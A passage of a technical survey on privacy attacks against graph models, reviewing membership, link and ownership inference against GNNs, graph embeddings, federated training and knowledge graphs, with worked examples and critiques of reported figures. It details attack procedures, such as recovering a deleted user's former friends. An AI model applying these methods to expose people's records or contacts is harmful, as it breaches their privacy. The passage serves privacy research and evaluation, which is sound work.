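Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, had already combined an encoder with clustering to attack other kinds of neural network, but their decoder instead has to reconstruct quantities known to differ between members and non-members, such as the loss, the confidence in the correct class, and the gradient size. The single number the encoder produces therefore has to contain information relevant to membership.

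#### Two readings of the results

Duddu and colleagues tested the vector attack on GraphSAGE, GCN, GAT and the topology adaptive GCN (TAGCN), which combines information from several distances within one layer. They report an advantage of 20% to 36% on Pubmed, 7% to 17% on Citeseer and 4% to 7% on Cora, depending on the architecture.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the average accuracy of 70% over the three data sets given in the introduction. Under the paper's formula, an advantage of 36% corresponds to an accuracy of 68%, and the best results on the three data sets average only 60% accuracy. If the figures are percentage points above 50%, the best results are 86%, 67% and 57%, which average exactly 70%.

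| Data set | Reported range | Accuracy if the range is an advantage | Accuracy if it is points above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 20–36% | 60–68% | 70–86% |
| Citeseer | 7–17% | 53.5–58.5% | 57–67% |
| Cora | 4–7% | 52–53.5% | 54–57% |

The abstract supports the higher reading. It describes the confidence attack as up to 28% better than guessing, which must mean 78% accuracy, and the vector attack as up to 36% better. The chart of the results supports the lower reading, because its axis is labelled "Inference Advantage", as it is in the chart for the attacks on predictions. The lower reading is safer to quote. Even on the higher reading, the 70% is an average over only the best architecture for each data set.

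On both readings, the vector attack works best on Pubmed and worst on Cora, the reverse of the confidence attack. Duddu and colleagues point to two-dimensional plots in which members and non-members are visibly further apart for Pubmed. The mix of classes in the two groups may also contribute. The training sets had exactly 20 papers per class, which suggests that the members were balanced across classes, but the test nodes may not have been. If one class makes up a third of the members but only a fifth of the non-members, an attack that only recognises this class has an advantage of 0.13. *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) similarly warns that training and test nodes in a graph are not always statistically exchangeable. An attack can then succeed because of how the nodes were selected, even if training left no trace on them.

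#### Naming the clusters

K-means returns two groups without indicating which contains the members. If the attacker swaps the labels, an accuracy of 68% becomes 32%. Nasr and colleagues solve this by labeling the group with the larger gradients as non-members, since training shrinks the gradients of members. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of their paper that their attacker has to know the membership of a few nodes.

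The number of known nodes the attacker needs depends on how well the clusters match membership. If half the known nodes are members and the attacker uses a majority vote among them to decide which cluster is the member cluster, about 20 known nodes are enough for 95% reliability for the best Pubmed result, on the lower reading. The best Cora result requires about 550 on the lower reading. Even on the higher reading it requires about 140, and the Cora model had only 140 labelled training nodes in total.

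Unequal group sizes are another difficulty for K-means. Nasr and colleagues tested equal numbers of members and non-members, where two clusters of similar size are plausible. With 1,000 non-members and 60 members, K-means may split the non-members between two clusters and scatter the members across both.

#### What vectors add to predictions

A GNN computes the prediction vector from the node embedding, so an attacker with the embedding and the final weights can also run the confidence attack. On Cora, that attack would be more accurate, at 78% compared with at most 57% for clustering. The weak clustering result on Cora is therefore due to the method and does not show that the embeddings leak little.

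Nasr and colleagues measured how much hidden vectors help an attacker who has labelled examples. Their attack on an image classifier reached 74.6% accuracy using the prediction vector, 74.1% using the layer before it and 72.9% using the layer before that. Combining all three also gave 74.6%. Gradients were more useful, raising accuracy from 54.5% to 74.3% against another image classifier. Computing them requires the model's weights and the record's true class, and the attacker had tens of thousands of known members. Duddu and colleagues did not try gradients on graphs.

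Duddu and colleagues ran all their membership tests on GNNs trained with class labels, and used DeepWalk and Node2Vec only to infer people's gender and location. Zhang and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they present the membership results as general, covering a wide range of methods that includes those two.

### Deeper networks

Duddu and colleagues also repeated the confidence attack on networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16 layers. Between two and six layers, the attack's accuracy on GCN fell by 8%. Training accuracy stayed the same over this range while test accuracy fell, so the gap between them grew. With more than eight layers, the networks lost all predictive power. Elsewhere they write that they used only GraphSAGE for attacks on predictions, so the depth test must be an exception.

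This runs against what the usual link between overfitting and membership inference would suggest. Duddu and colleagues explain it by over-smoothing. Each additional layer averages a node's features over a wider neighbourhood, which makes the nodes' vectors more alike. For example, if a graph has only two linked nodes, with feature values 1 and 0, and each layer replaces both values with their average, both become 0.5 after one layer and stay equal in every later one. In a large graph this happens gradually, but as member and non-member vectors become more similar, so do their confidence scores.

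The explanation is plausible if the graphs had enough edges. If the target model trained on nearly isolated nodes, little smoothing could have happened during training, and any smoothing must have come from the edges present at prediction time.

The gap and the attack's success can also move in opposite directions for a simpler reason. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct class has the largest probability, while the confidence attack depends on how large that probability is. A shallow network might give a member's correct class a probability of 0.97, and a deeper one 0.60. Both predictions are correct, so training accuracy does not change, but the member no longer stands out. In a different experiment, Khosla later found that when the model made predictions without any edges, the performance gap could likewise grow while the membership advantage fell.

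The decline in the confidence attack does not show that deeper networks are more private. Yeom and colleagues showed that in some cases an attack's advantage is directly proportional to the generalisation error. One such attack accepts every correctly classified node as a member, and its advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. If training accuracy stays at 100% while test accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, this attack's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. An attacker who knew the papers' true topics could therefore have done better against the six-layer networks than against the two-layer ones.

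## Testing a graph node with shadow models and its neighbours

The shadow-model attack of Duddu and colleagues did worse than a simple confidence threshold, but two studies from 2021 made the method the standard attack on graph neural networks. One, by Olatunji and colleagues, compared how much different models and graphs leak. The other, by He and colleagues, examined what an attacker gains by submitting a node's neighbours along with it. The success rates in both studies are dated and come mostly from small graphs. In 2025, Lassila and colleagues tested attack classifiers of this type and found that they did no better than guessing on the larger data sets.

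### Attacks on the whole prediction vector

Olatunji and colleagues train the target model on part of a graph and give the attacker the whole graph, without revealing which part the model trained on. In their full-graph setting, edges connect members to non-members, so the neighbours the attacker submits with a member may differ from those in training. In their separate-subgraph setting, no edge connects the two groups, so a member's neighbours are the same as in training.

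The attack follows the usual three phases, using the target model's outputs as training labels for the shadow model. True labels worked about as well, so the attacker doesn't have to query the target about every shadow node. The attack classifier is a small neural network that takes a node's whole prediction vector as input.

The targets were two-layer versions of GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and SGC (a GCN without the non-linear step). The data sets were Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and two larger graphs, Flickr (89,250 nodes) and Reddit (232,965 nodes). GCN and SGC generally leaked the most and GAT the least. In a full-graph trial with noise too weak to change the predicted classes, the attack on GCN had an AUC of 0.88 on Citeseer, 0.82 on Flickr, 0.81 on Cora and 0.68 on Pubmed. The attack should do at least about as well without the noise. In the separate-subgraph setting, the attack reached a precision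 of 0.81 against GCN on Reddit, but it was close to guessing against GAT and GraphSAGE on Pubmed, Flickr and Reddit.

Olatunji and colleagues suggest that GAT and GraphSAGE leak less because GAT's learned edge weights and GraphSAGE's sampling of neighbours keep the models from encoding the exact training graph. Sampling fewer neighbours lowered the attack's AUC, which supports the explanation for GraphSAGE.

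### Overfitting and class balance

Olatunji and colleagues conclude that graph structure contributes more to the leak than overfitting does, but their data sets give this mixed support. Among the three citation networks, Citeseer was the most vulnerable with every model, yet its training nodes had only 0.41 neighbours each on average, so at least 59% of them had none. Structure can hardly be the main cause there. They point to Citeseer's 3,703 features, since more features give a model more parameters for memorising its training nodes.

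They also tested overfitting directly by training models on Flickr until they overfitted. The attack's precision and recall fell for every model except GAT.

| Target | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision | Attack recall | Precision of the correct-class rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| GAT | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| SGC | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
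| GraphSAGE | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

*Overfitted models on Flickr. The last column is calculated for an attacker who accepts every correctly classified node as a member, with equal numbers of members and non-members. The recall of this rule equals the training accuracy.*

Olatunji and colleagues explain that the overfitted models were also very confident about non-members, usually wrongly, so confidence no longer separated the two groups. But an attacker who knows the true classes can use those wrong answers. Against GCN, the correct-class rule has the same recall as the trained attack and much higher precision. Overfitting therefore weakened this attack without making the models more private. The GCN was an extreme case, since its 13% accuracy is about what random guessing among seven classes would achieve. GAT is better evidence for their view, because it had the smallest gap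 between training and test accuracy, and the attack on it had the highest precision. However, its test accuracy varied widely between runs.

Some of the attack's success may come from how Olatunji and colleagues chose the nodes. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks*, Conti and colleagues report that the earlier study balanced the classes in the training data but drew the test nodes at random. The training set sizes are consistent with this, since the 630 Cora training nodes divide into exactly 90 for each of seven classes. If a class is rarer among non-members than among members, a prediction of that class is evidence of membership, even if training on a node did not change the model's output for it. An attack classifier that receives the whole prediction vector can learn this. When Conti and colleagues sampled nodes the same way for their own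 attack on a GAT model, the attack's accuracy on the citation network DBLP was 0.664, compared with 0.594 when classes were balanced among both members and non-members.

### Submitting a node alone or with its neighbours

He and colleagues designed three attacks that differ in the query graph. All three require a shadow graph on which the attacker can train.

- The 0-hop attack requires only the features of the node in question. The attacker submits the node as a graph of its own, linked only to itself.
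- The 2-hop attack also requires the features of the nodes within two steps and the edges among them. The attacker may have an incomplete version of this neighbourhood, and doesn't need to know which of the neighbours are members.
- The combined attack uses the answers to both queries. It requires no more knowledge than the 2-hop attack, because anyone who has the neighbourhood also has the node.

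The attack classifier receives only the two largest probabilities from each query, in descending order. These do not show which class the model predicted, so the classifier cannot use class balance in the direct way described above.

A small invented graph shows why the two queries give different answers. Paper A cites paper B, and B cites paper C. A model classifies each paper as medicine or physics. Its only feature is how medical the paper's vocabulary is, which is 0.2 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.2 for C. In each of two layers, every paper's value becomes the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. The probability of "medicine" is σ(4x), where x is the final value.

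If the attacker submits A alone, there is nothing to average it with, so its value stays at 0.2. The probability is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the prediction vector is (0.69, 0.31).

If the attacker submits all three papers and both edges, the first layer gives A the value (0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.6 and B the value (0.2 + 1.0 + 1.2) / 3 = 0.8. The second layer gives A the average of these, 0.7. The probability is now σ(2.8), or 0.94, and the prediction vector is (0.94, 0.06).

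Suppose the model trained on B and C but not on A, and the attack classifier has learned to treat a confidence above 0.85 as a sign of membership. The 0-hop attack correctly labels A a non-member, and the 2-hop attack wrongly labels it a member. He and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, where the two attacks recognised similar shares of the members but the 2-hop attack mislabelled more non-members. They suggest that member nodes in a non-member's neighbourhood cause these errors. In the example, the neighbours' strongly medical vocabulary would cause the same error even if the model had not trained on those neighbours.

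#### When neighbours help

He and colleagues randomly split each data set into four equal parts, which served as the target model's members, the target model's non-members, the shadow model's members and the shadow model's non-members. They attacked GraphSAGE, GAT and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' features instead of averaging them.

| Data set | 0-hop | 2-hop | Combined |
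|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.754 | 0.671 | 0.767 |
| Citeseer | 0.791 | 0.700 | 0.801 |
| Cora-full | 0.754 | 0.723 | 0.767 |
| Lastfm | 0.686 | 0.637 | 0.687 |

*Attack accuracy against GraphSAGE. Cora-full is an extended version of Cora, and Lastfm is a social network.*

The random split probably favours the 0-hop attack. A training graph with a quarter of the nodes keeps only about a quarter of each node's neighbours. On Citeseer that leaves an average of about 0.7, so roughly 30% of members or more had no neighbours during training. For those members, a 0-hop query repeats the training input exactly, but a 2-hop query can add neighbours that were absent from training.

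Adding the neighbourhood to the 0-hop query improved attack accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points against GraphSAGE. The gain was larger against GAT on Citeseer, where accuracy rose from 0.798 to 0.825. An attacker who has only the node's features is therefore almost as accurate as one who also has its neighbourhood.

The 2-hop attack works best on nodes that resemble their neighbours. On Citeseer, its AUC was 0.657 for nodes whose average cosine similarity to their neighbourhood was below 0.25, and 0.829 for those above 0.75. This makes sense because averaging similar features changes them little. If B and C in the example had the same value as A, both queries would return 0.69.

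Nodes with many neighbours are somewhat protected because their own features count for less in training. On Cora, the 0-hop attack had an AUC of 0.849 for the quarter of nodes with the fewest edges and 0.775 for the quarter with the most.

Unlike Olatunji and colleagues, He and colleagues found that the attack's accuracy rose strongly with overfitting. Against GraphSAGE, the 2-hop attack had an accuracy of 0.637 on Lastfm, where the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.164, and 0.700 on Citeseer, where the gap was 0.261. The findings are compatible because He and colleagues compared models from ordinary training, while Olatunji and colleagues overfitted some models until they were nearly useless on new nodes.

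#### Shadow data from another source

The attacker's data did not have to resemble the target's closely. The combined attack on a GraphSAGE model trained on Cora reached an accuracy of 0.775 with a shadow model trained on Citeseer and 0.767 with one trained on other Cora nodes. The worst mismatch, Lastfm as shadow data for Cora-full, lowered accuracy from 0.767 to 0.705. This robustness may be because two sorted probabilities contain nothing specific to a topic, unlike the word pairs in the attack on emails.

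The attacks' success varied when Conti and colleagues repeated them with balanced classes and target models trained to limit overfitting. The 0-hop attack still reached an accuracy of 0.691 against GCN on Cora_ML, a version of Cora, but on Pubmed its accuracy was between 0.498 and 0.506 for all four architectures. The Pubmed models' training and test accuracy differed by only about two to six points, so there was little overfitting to exploit.

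### Whole graphs as records

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Membership Inference Attacks to GNN for Graph Classification*, tested models that classify whole graphs, such as proteins. Each record is a graph with no edges to any other, so the attacker submits the complete record without having to choose which neighbours to include.

Their trained attack uses a shadow model and a classifier in the usual way. They measured success by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On DD, a collection of 1,178 protein graphs, the attack scored 0.885 against a gated GCN but only 0.552 against a network that ignores the edges. That network also overfitted much less, so ignoring the edges may not explain the lower score. On a different protein collection, the correlation between the attack's F1 score and the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.81 for GCN, while the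 number of nodes and edges hardly mattered.

This attack also worked on a large data set, scoring 0.826 against a deep GCN trained on protein graphs from a collection of 158,000. The GCN's test accuracy was 41 points below its training accuracy, so the result does not contradict the poor performance of trained classifiers on large graphs of nodes.

Wu and colleagues also tried thresholds on five measures of confidence, including the largest probability and the cross-entropy loss calculated as if the predicted class were correct. They conclude that thresholds can do even better than the trained attack, and that cross-entropy is by far the best measure. Neither conclusion is secure. If half the candidates are members, calling every graph a member gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667. Against GIN, the cross-entropy threshold had an F1 score between 0.665 and 0.674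 on four of five data sets, about the same as calling every graph a member.

The comparison between measures has a different problem. With two classes, a prediction vector contains only one independent number, because the probabilities add up to 1. All five measures rank the graphs by that number, so they should allow the same attack. Yet on DD, which has two classes, the largest probability scored 0.406 against the gated GCN and cross-entropy scored 0.845. The difference must come from how Wu and colleagues set the thresholds.

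### Access to labels only

When He and colleagues gave their combined attack only the predicted labels, its accuracy against GraphSAGE on Cora-full fell from 0.767 to 0.537. Conti and colleagues recovered some of the lost information by altering the query. Their attacker knows the node's true class and its direct neighbours, and has shadow data. The attacker replaces a growing share of the node's features with extreme values, removes its edges one by one, and records whether the model still classifies the node and its neighbours correctly. A classifier trained on the same kind of records from a shadow model then predicts whether the node is a member.

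The attack's accuracy was between 0.557 and 0.613 for four architectures on four citation networks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found only 2.6% to 6.5% of members. Its accuracy against GCN on Pubmed was 0.596, compared with roughly 0.51 for attacks that use probabilities, but the comparison is uneven because only this attack uses the node's true class. Knowing the class helps a lot on Cora_ML, where labelling every correctly classified node a member would give an accuracy of 0.594 against GCN, close to the full attack's 0.613. On Pubmed the same rule would give only 0.52, so the altered queries contribute more there.

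Neighbours are more useful when the attacker sees only labels. In the Cora_ML test with GCN, the attacker learned most from whether the model still classified a node correctly after the attacker set all the node's features to the minimum but kept its edges. The model's prediction then depends largely on the node's neighbours.

*Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Dai and Lu, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole graphs, without a trained attack classifier. The attack repeatedly alters a graph's features, measures how stable the predicted label is, and compares the result with a threshold. Its best accuracy was 0.825, close to that of attacks with access to probabilities.

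### Which participant owns a node

In federated learning, a successful attack might reveal which participant holds a record, as well as whether the record was used in training. If several hospitals train a model together, knowing which one holds a patient's record reveals where that person was treated. In *Who Owns This Sample*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who is one of the participants. The attacker receives the shared model after every round and intercepts the gradients that the others send to the server.

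For the membership test, the attacker trains a classifier on first-layer embeddings of a public graph of the same kind, such as another citation network. When the shared model was a GCN, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.84 on Cora, about 0.86 on Citeseer and 0.65 to 0.72 on Pubmed, depending on how the server combined the updates. When it was a GAT, the AUC was between 0.59 and 0.65 over six data sets. These figures are somewhat higher than a real attacker would get, because Li and colleagues report results from the public graph that worked best for each target, and a real attacker could not identify that graph without known members.

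To find a node's owner, the attacker first reconstructs each participant's graph by starting from an invented graph and adjusting its features and edges until it produces gradients close to the intercepted ones. The attacker then computes embeddings for the reconstructed nodes and averages them by class for each participant. Finally, the attacker assigns the node to the participant whose average for the node's class has the highest cosine similarity to the node's embedding.

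On DBLP, with the standard method of averaging updates, this attack identified the right owner for 53% of nodes with three participants and 23% with ten, compared with 33% and 10% for random guessing. Across DBLP and two other networks, with five ways of combining updates, accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% with three participants and from 14% to 29% with ten.

Random guessing is too weak a baseline for this attack. Li and colleagues divided the graphs with an algorithm that keeps connected nodes together, so some participants had far more nodes of a given class than others. The attack uses the node's true class, and Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can also infer the classes in each participant's data from the gradients. If three participants hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the papers on a topic, an attacker who always guesses the participant with the most will identify the right one for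 60% of those papers without comparing any embeddings.

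## Testing links and facts in graph embeddings trained without class labels

DeepWalk and Node2Vec give an attacker no confidence score, and every node in their published table is a known member. The table may still reveal edges, and people who openly have a social network account may not want others to know who their contacts are.

### What random walks record about an edge

Both methods train skip-gram on random walks, so an attacker can treat a high similarity score between two nodes as evidence that they shared an edge, just as a high score between two words is evidence that they appeared in the same window.

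In an invented network with 1,000 friendships, Ana and Ben are friends, have five friends each, and have no friend in common. Each window reaches two steps along the walk in each direction. A walk at Ana moves to Ben one time in five, so Ben fills 20% of the places next to her. He fills none of the places two steps away, because no mutual friend connects them, so he fills 10% of the places in her windows overall. The 1,000 friendships have 2,000 ends, and five of those are Ben's, so by chance he would fill only 0.25% of the places. The pair therefore occurs 40 times as often as expected by chance, whereas two strangers in distant parts of the network never share a window.

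Carla and Dan are not friends, but they have the same five friends, each of whom has five friends in total. Dan never comes directly after Carla in a walk, but the walk reaches him two steps after her one time in five. He therefore also fills 10% of the places in her windows, 40 times the chance level. Under Levy and Goldberg's formula, this pair has the same ideal product of central and context vectors as Ana and Ben. The cosine between two central vectors is even more misleading, because it is higher for the non-friends than for the friends. Walks from Carla and from Dan have the same distribution from the first step on, so an ideal embedding gives them identical vectors, with a cosine of 1. Ana's and Ben's vectors differ, so their cosine is lower.

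The example also shows that an edge leaves a clear trace when the two people would never share a window without it, as with Ana and Ben. Carla and Dan already share windows, so a new friendship between them would only raise their ratio from 40 to about 56.

### Tests on four embedding methods

In *Link Membership Inference Attacks against Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, Wang and Wang (2023) attacked DeepWalk, Node2Vec, LINE and the graph autoencoder (GAE). LINE trains directly on linked pairs of nodes. GAE uses a graph convolutional network (GCN) to compute a vector zᵢ for each node i, and trains these vectors so that σ(zᵢ · zⱼ) predicts whether nodes i and j have an edge. GAE therefore has a kind of confidence score, though for edges instead of classes.

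For each pair of nodes, the attacker computes the dot product, the cosine similarity and the Euclidean distance of the two vectors. An attacker with no other data divides the pairs into two groups with K-means and labels the more similar group as edges. This avoids the difficulty, in the attack on node vectors, of deciding which group is which. An attacker with a shadow graph trains embeddings on samples of it, then trains a small neural network to recognise edges from the three measures.

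The tests used four networks from earlier experiments (Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Lastfm) and a DBLP co-author network. Accuracy ranged from 0.62 to 0.93 with clustering, from 0.67 to 0.95 with a shadow graph from the same data set, and from 0.56 to 0.95 with shadow graphs from other data sets.

| Data set | Node2Vec | DeepWalk | LINE | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
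| Lastfm | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Cora | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Citeseer | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Pubmed | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

*Share of edges that the shadow-graph attack of Wang and Wang found at a false positive rate of 1%.*

The two figures of 0.99 call for caution because Wang and Wang also report two results for LINE on Cora that cannot both be correct. They say a rival attack found 95% of edges at the same false positive rate but had an AUC of only 0.60. Finding that many edges at that rate implies an AUC of at least 0.94.

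A false positive rate of 1% is also far too high for scanning a whole graph. Cora has about 3.67 million pairs of nodes and 5,429 edges, or one edge per 675 pairs. At the rates in the table, the attack on Node2Vec would flag about 1,300 edges and 36,600 unlinked pairs, so only 3% of the flagged pairs would be edges. Even at a true positive rate of 0.99, the share would be only 13%. The attack is more useful to someone who already suspects a particular link.

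Wang and Wang found that embeddings were most exposed when training considered only direct neighbours, and that adding the second step caused most of the drop in exposure. This fits the direct product in the example, since with one-step windows Ben would fill a fifth of the places in Ana's windows and Dan none in Carla's. The result is harder to explain for the cosine, because with one-step windows Ana and Ben would share no context. Friends in real networks usually have some friends in common, which may explain why the attack still works. Embeddings with more dimensions also leaked more.

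Other attacks try to recover many edges at once. Duddu and colleagues trained a decoder on the vectors and edges of a known part of a graph, then used it to infer links elsewhere in the graph. With vectors from GNNs, its average accuracy was 80%. *Finding MNEMON*, by Shen, Han and colleagues, recovers edges from the matrix of node embeddings without querying the model that produced it. When a GNN does predict classes, an attacker can also test for links by comparing prediction vectors. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) does this with Manhattan and Euclidean distances.

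### Training edges and predictable edges

People use graph embeddings to predict missing links, such as friendships that a social network could suggest. A good embedding gives a high score to two people who are likely to be friends, even if the training graph had no edge between them. A membership inference attack therefore has to distinguish edges the model trained on from missing edges that are easy to predict.

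Wang and Wang's test cannot show whether an attack detects training edges or just real edges, because its non-members are random pairs without an edge. If an embedding gave every real friendship the same high score, whether or not it was in the training graph, the attack would do very well against random pairs but no better than guessing against real friendships held out of training. A fair test needs these held-out edges as non-members, ideally matched to the training edges by number of neighbours and mutual friends.

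Whether a high score comes from a memorised edge or from mutual friends matters to a person who asks for the edge's removal. Retraining without the edge would help if the embedding had memorised it, but a score that came from mutual friends would stay high. Someone who wants to expose a friendship may not care about the distinction, since a correct guess does the same harm either way.

### Recovering the neighbours of a deleted node

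Ellers, Cochez and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attacks on Network Embeddings*, designed an attack that comes closer to isolating the trace of training. A user leaves a social network, and the operator deletes the user's node, edges and vector but keeps everyone else's vectors unchanged. The attacker has the remaining network and vectors, knows how the operator trained them, and tries to identify the user's former friends:

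1. Train a new embedding on the remaining network.
2. Measure how the distance between every two remaining nodes differs between the old and new embeddings.
3. Summarise each node's changes as a histogram with ten bins, and add its number of neighbours.
4. Delete further nodes, whose neighbours the attacker knows, and repeat the comparison to obtain labelled examples.
5. Train a classifier on these examples and apply it to the node the operator deleted.

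Ordinary link prediction has little information to use here, since the attacker has no features, vector or edges for the deleted node. The new embedding also shows how close the remaining nodes would be without it. But well-connected people are more likely to be friends with any given person, so ranking nodes by their number of neighbours should already beat guessing. Ellers and colleagues do not report how well this ranking would perform.

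They tested four methods on networks of 1,000 to 2,000 nodes. On a sample of Facebook friendships, the attack on Node2Vec had an AUC of 0.72, and 41% of its ten top-ranked candidates were real neighbours. For HOPE, which factorises a matrix of connections, the figures were 0.91 and 60%. HOPE gives nearly the same vectors on every run, whereas Node2Vec's vectors vary with random choices in training, which hides part of the change. Averaging distances over several embeddings of each network improved the attack on Node2Vec.

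Ellers and colleagues conclude that people with few connections are hard to attack, because few of the top ten candidates were their neighbours. This seems wrong for HOPE. Most of these people had only about one neighbour, so even a perfect ranking would score about 10%. The attack on HOPE scored 12% on Facebook and 10% on another social network, with an AUC of 1.00 on both, so it ranked the few real neighbours at or near the top.

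Recent work on removing edges from GNNs raises the same question of how to interpret a high score. *Lethe* (D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 methods meant to make a model forget an edge without full retraining. The attacker has the altered model and the remaining graph, and must distinguish forgotten edges from pairs of nodes that were never linked. A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten edges could still score them above random pairs, so the right baseline is the attacker's AUC on that model rather than 0.5. D'Angelo and colleagues also expect an edge to leave a weaker trace when many other paths connect its endpoints, as with Carla and Dan.

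### Contrastive graph encoders

Contrastive training also needs no class labels. It makes altered copies of a graph, called views, usually by randomly removing or adding edges. The encoder learns to give a node similar vectors in two views and to make them different from other nodes' vectors. This tends to make the vectors less sensitive to any single edge.

*GCL-Leak* (Wang and Wang, 2024) attacked four such encoders. The attacker is the server in federated learning, which receives the node vectors for every view and can run the encoder on a shadow graph. The similarity of two nodes' vectors in a view revealed little about whether that view contained an edge between them, but it partly revealed whether the original graph did. The attacker therefore combines the similarities from many views. For each pair of nodes, it trains the attack classifier using only the shadow views that match the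 original shadow graph in whether the pair is linked.

The attack's accuracy was 0.83 to 1.00 when the shadow graph came from the same data set and 0.57 to 0.80 when it came from a different one. More views helped the attacker, and altering more edges in each view generally reduced accuracy. Another attack that used only the final vectors was 0.08 to 0.33 less accurate, so outsiders who have only a published table of vectors should expect less success.

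The paper is unclear about which pairs of nodes counted as non-members in the attack. Its description of the method defines them as unconnected pairs, but its experimental setup designates 30% of the graph's real edges as non-members. If the encoders had not trained on those edges, the attack would have had to distinguish training edges from edges that are merely predictable, which is harder than distinguishing edges from unconnected pairs. An accuracy of 1.00 on that harder test would be very surprising for encoders trained to ignore the removal of an edge, so the easier test seems more likely.

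### Facts in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a head, a relation and a tail, such as (patient 17, has, diabetes). Membership inference tests whether a whole triple was in the training data. One embedding method, TransE, gives each part a vector and trains the vectors so that the head plus the relation is close to the tail. If the vector of patient 17 is (1.0, 0.5), that of "has" is (0.5, 1.0) and that of "diabetes" is (1.4, 1.6), the head and relation sum to (1.5, 1.5), which is about 0.14 from the tail. A small distance means the model scores the fact as plausible.

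Training compares each true triple with a corrupted one, such as (patient 17, has, malaria), and minimises

max(0, γ + distance of the true triple − distance of the corrupted triple)

The loss depends only on the difference between the distances. With γ = 1, a model with distances of 0.4 and 1.6 has the same loss, zero, as one with distances of 2.4 and 3.6. A distance of 2 would suggest a false fact in the first model and a well-learned one in the second. Unlike class probabilities, which add up to 1, these distances have no fixed scale, so no single threshold can serve as a confidence test for all models.

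Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Knowledge Graphs*, tried three ways around this:

- **With shadow data**, the attacker trains a similar model on other triples and learns from its scores where members and non-members differ.
- **With scores alone**, the attacker converts the scores of many candidates into losses and accepts every triple whose loss is below the average.
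- **With labels alone**, the attacker accepts every true triple that the model classifies as true.

They tested TransE, TransH, DistMult and ComplEx. TransH extends TransE by projecting the entities onto a separate plane for each relation. DistMult multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ComplEx does much the same with complex numbers. The non-members were true triples held out of training, so this test, unlike the one with random pairs, measures whether an attack can tell which facts the model trained on rather than which facts are true.

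| Method | Medical: shadow | Medical: scores | Medical: labels | General: shadow | General: scores | General: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 95.4% | 94.8% | 64.2% | 83.6% | 82.9% | 57.6% |
| TransH | 95.8% | 95.4% | 61.8% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 60.3% |
| ComplEx | 99.7% | 94.0% | 69.2% | 84.0% | 72.7% | 59.8% |
| DistMult | 99.1% | 92.6% | 67.5% | 75.7% | 67.1% | 56.8% |

*Attack accuracy in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. "Medical" is DDB14, a graph of diseases, symptoms and drugs, and "general" is FB15K237, a standard benchmark. The attack with scores alone uses the logistic loss.*

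On the general graph, TransE classified about 85% of the held-out facts as true, so the label attack wrongly identified all of these as training members. The shadow attack on the same model misidentified only about 21% of held-out facts and still found 88% of members. The model's scores therefore contain information about training membership beyond whether it classifies a fact as true.

The shadow model must use a loss similar to the target model's. On the medical graph, a TransH shadow model gave 99.5% accuracy against TransE, but a DistMult shadow model gave 50% against TransH, because the two methods put their scores on different scales. The attack that uses only scores avoids this problem, but its threshold depends on the candidates. If none of them were members, some would still have a below-average loss, and the attacker would wrongly label them as members.

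Part of the success may come from recognising entities instead of facts. Wang and colleagues trained each target on about a quarter of the triples. For NELL-995, another of their data sets, this left about 38,600 training triples for 75,492 entities, so an entity appears in roughly one training triple on average and many appear in none. A held-out triple about an entity that is rare or absent in training is easy to recognise as a non-member even if the model has memorised no facts. On the general graph, entities average about 11 appearances, so this shortcut is much rarer, and average accuracy was the lowest of the five data sets. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to less overfitting, and both explanations may be right. Testing only held-out triples whose entities both appear in training would separate them.

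## Comparing a node's loss with what shadow models expect

A high similarity between two nodes may only mean that their link is easy to predict, and a high confidence in a node's class may only mean that the node is easy to classify. An attacker who applies one threshold to all nodes flags easy nodes, such as papers with typical vocabulary, and misses unusual nodes that the model has memorised but classifies with less confidence. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early membership attacks used one global threshold, and that calibrating the threshold to each record greatly improves the attacks.

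In 2025, Lassila and colleagues applied this calibration to graph nodes. Their attacker trains shadow models and checks what probability they give to a node's true class. A high probability from the target model counts as evidence of membership only if it exceeds what the attacker expects from the shadow models.

### The BASE score

Lassila and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. The attacker has a prior probability λ that the node was in the training set, and updates it according to how much better the target model fits the node than comparable models do. The simpler of their two attacks ignores the graph's edges. They call it BASE, for "Bayes-approximate membership status estimation", and its score is

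score = σ( −ℓ − log[ (1/K) Σₖ exp(−ℓₖ) ] + log[ λ / (1 − λ) ] )

Here ℓ is the target's loss on the node, ℓₖ is the loss of the k-th of K shadow models on the same node, and σ is the logistic function.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, exp(−ℓ) is the probability p that the target gives to the node's true class. The mean of exp(−ℓₖ) is then the shadow models' average probability for that class, m. At even prior odds the last term is zero, and the score simplifies to

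score = σ(log(p/m)) = p / (p + m)

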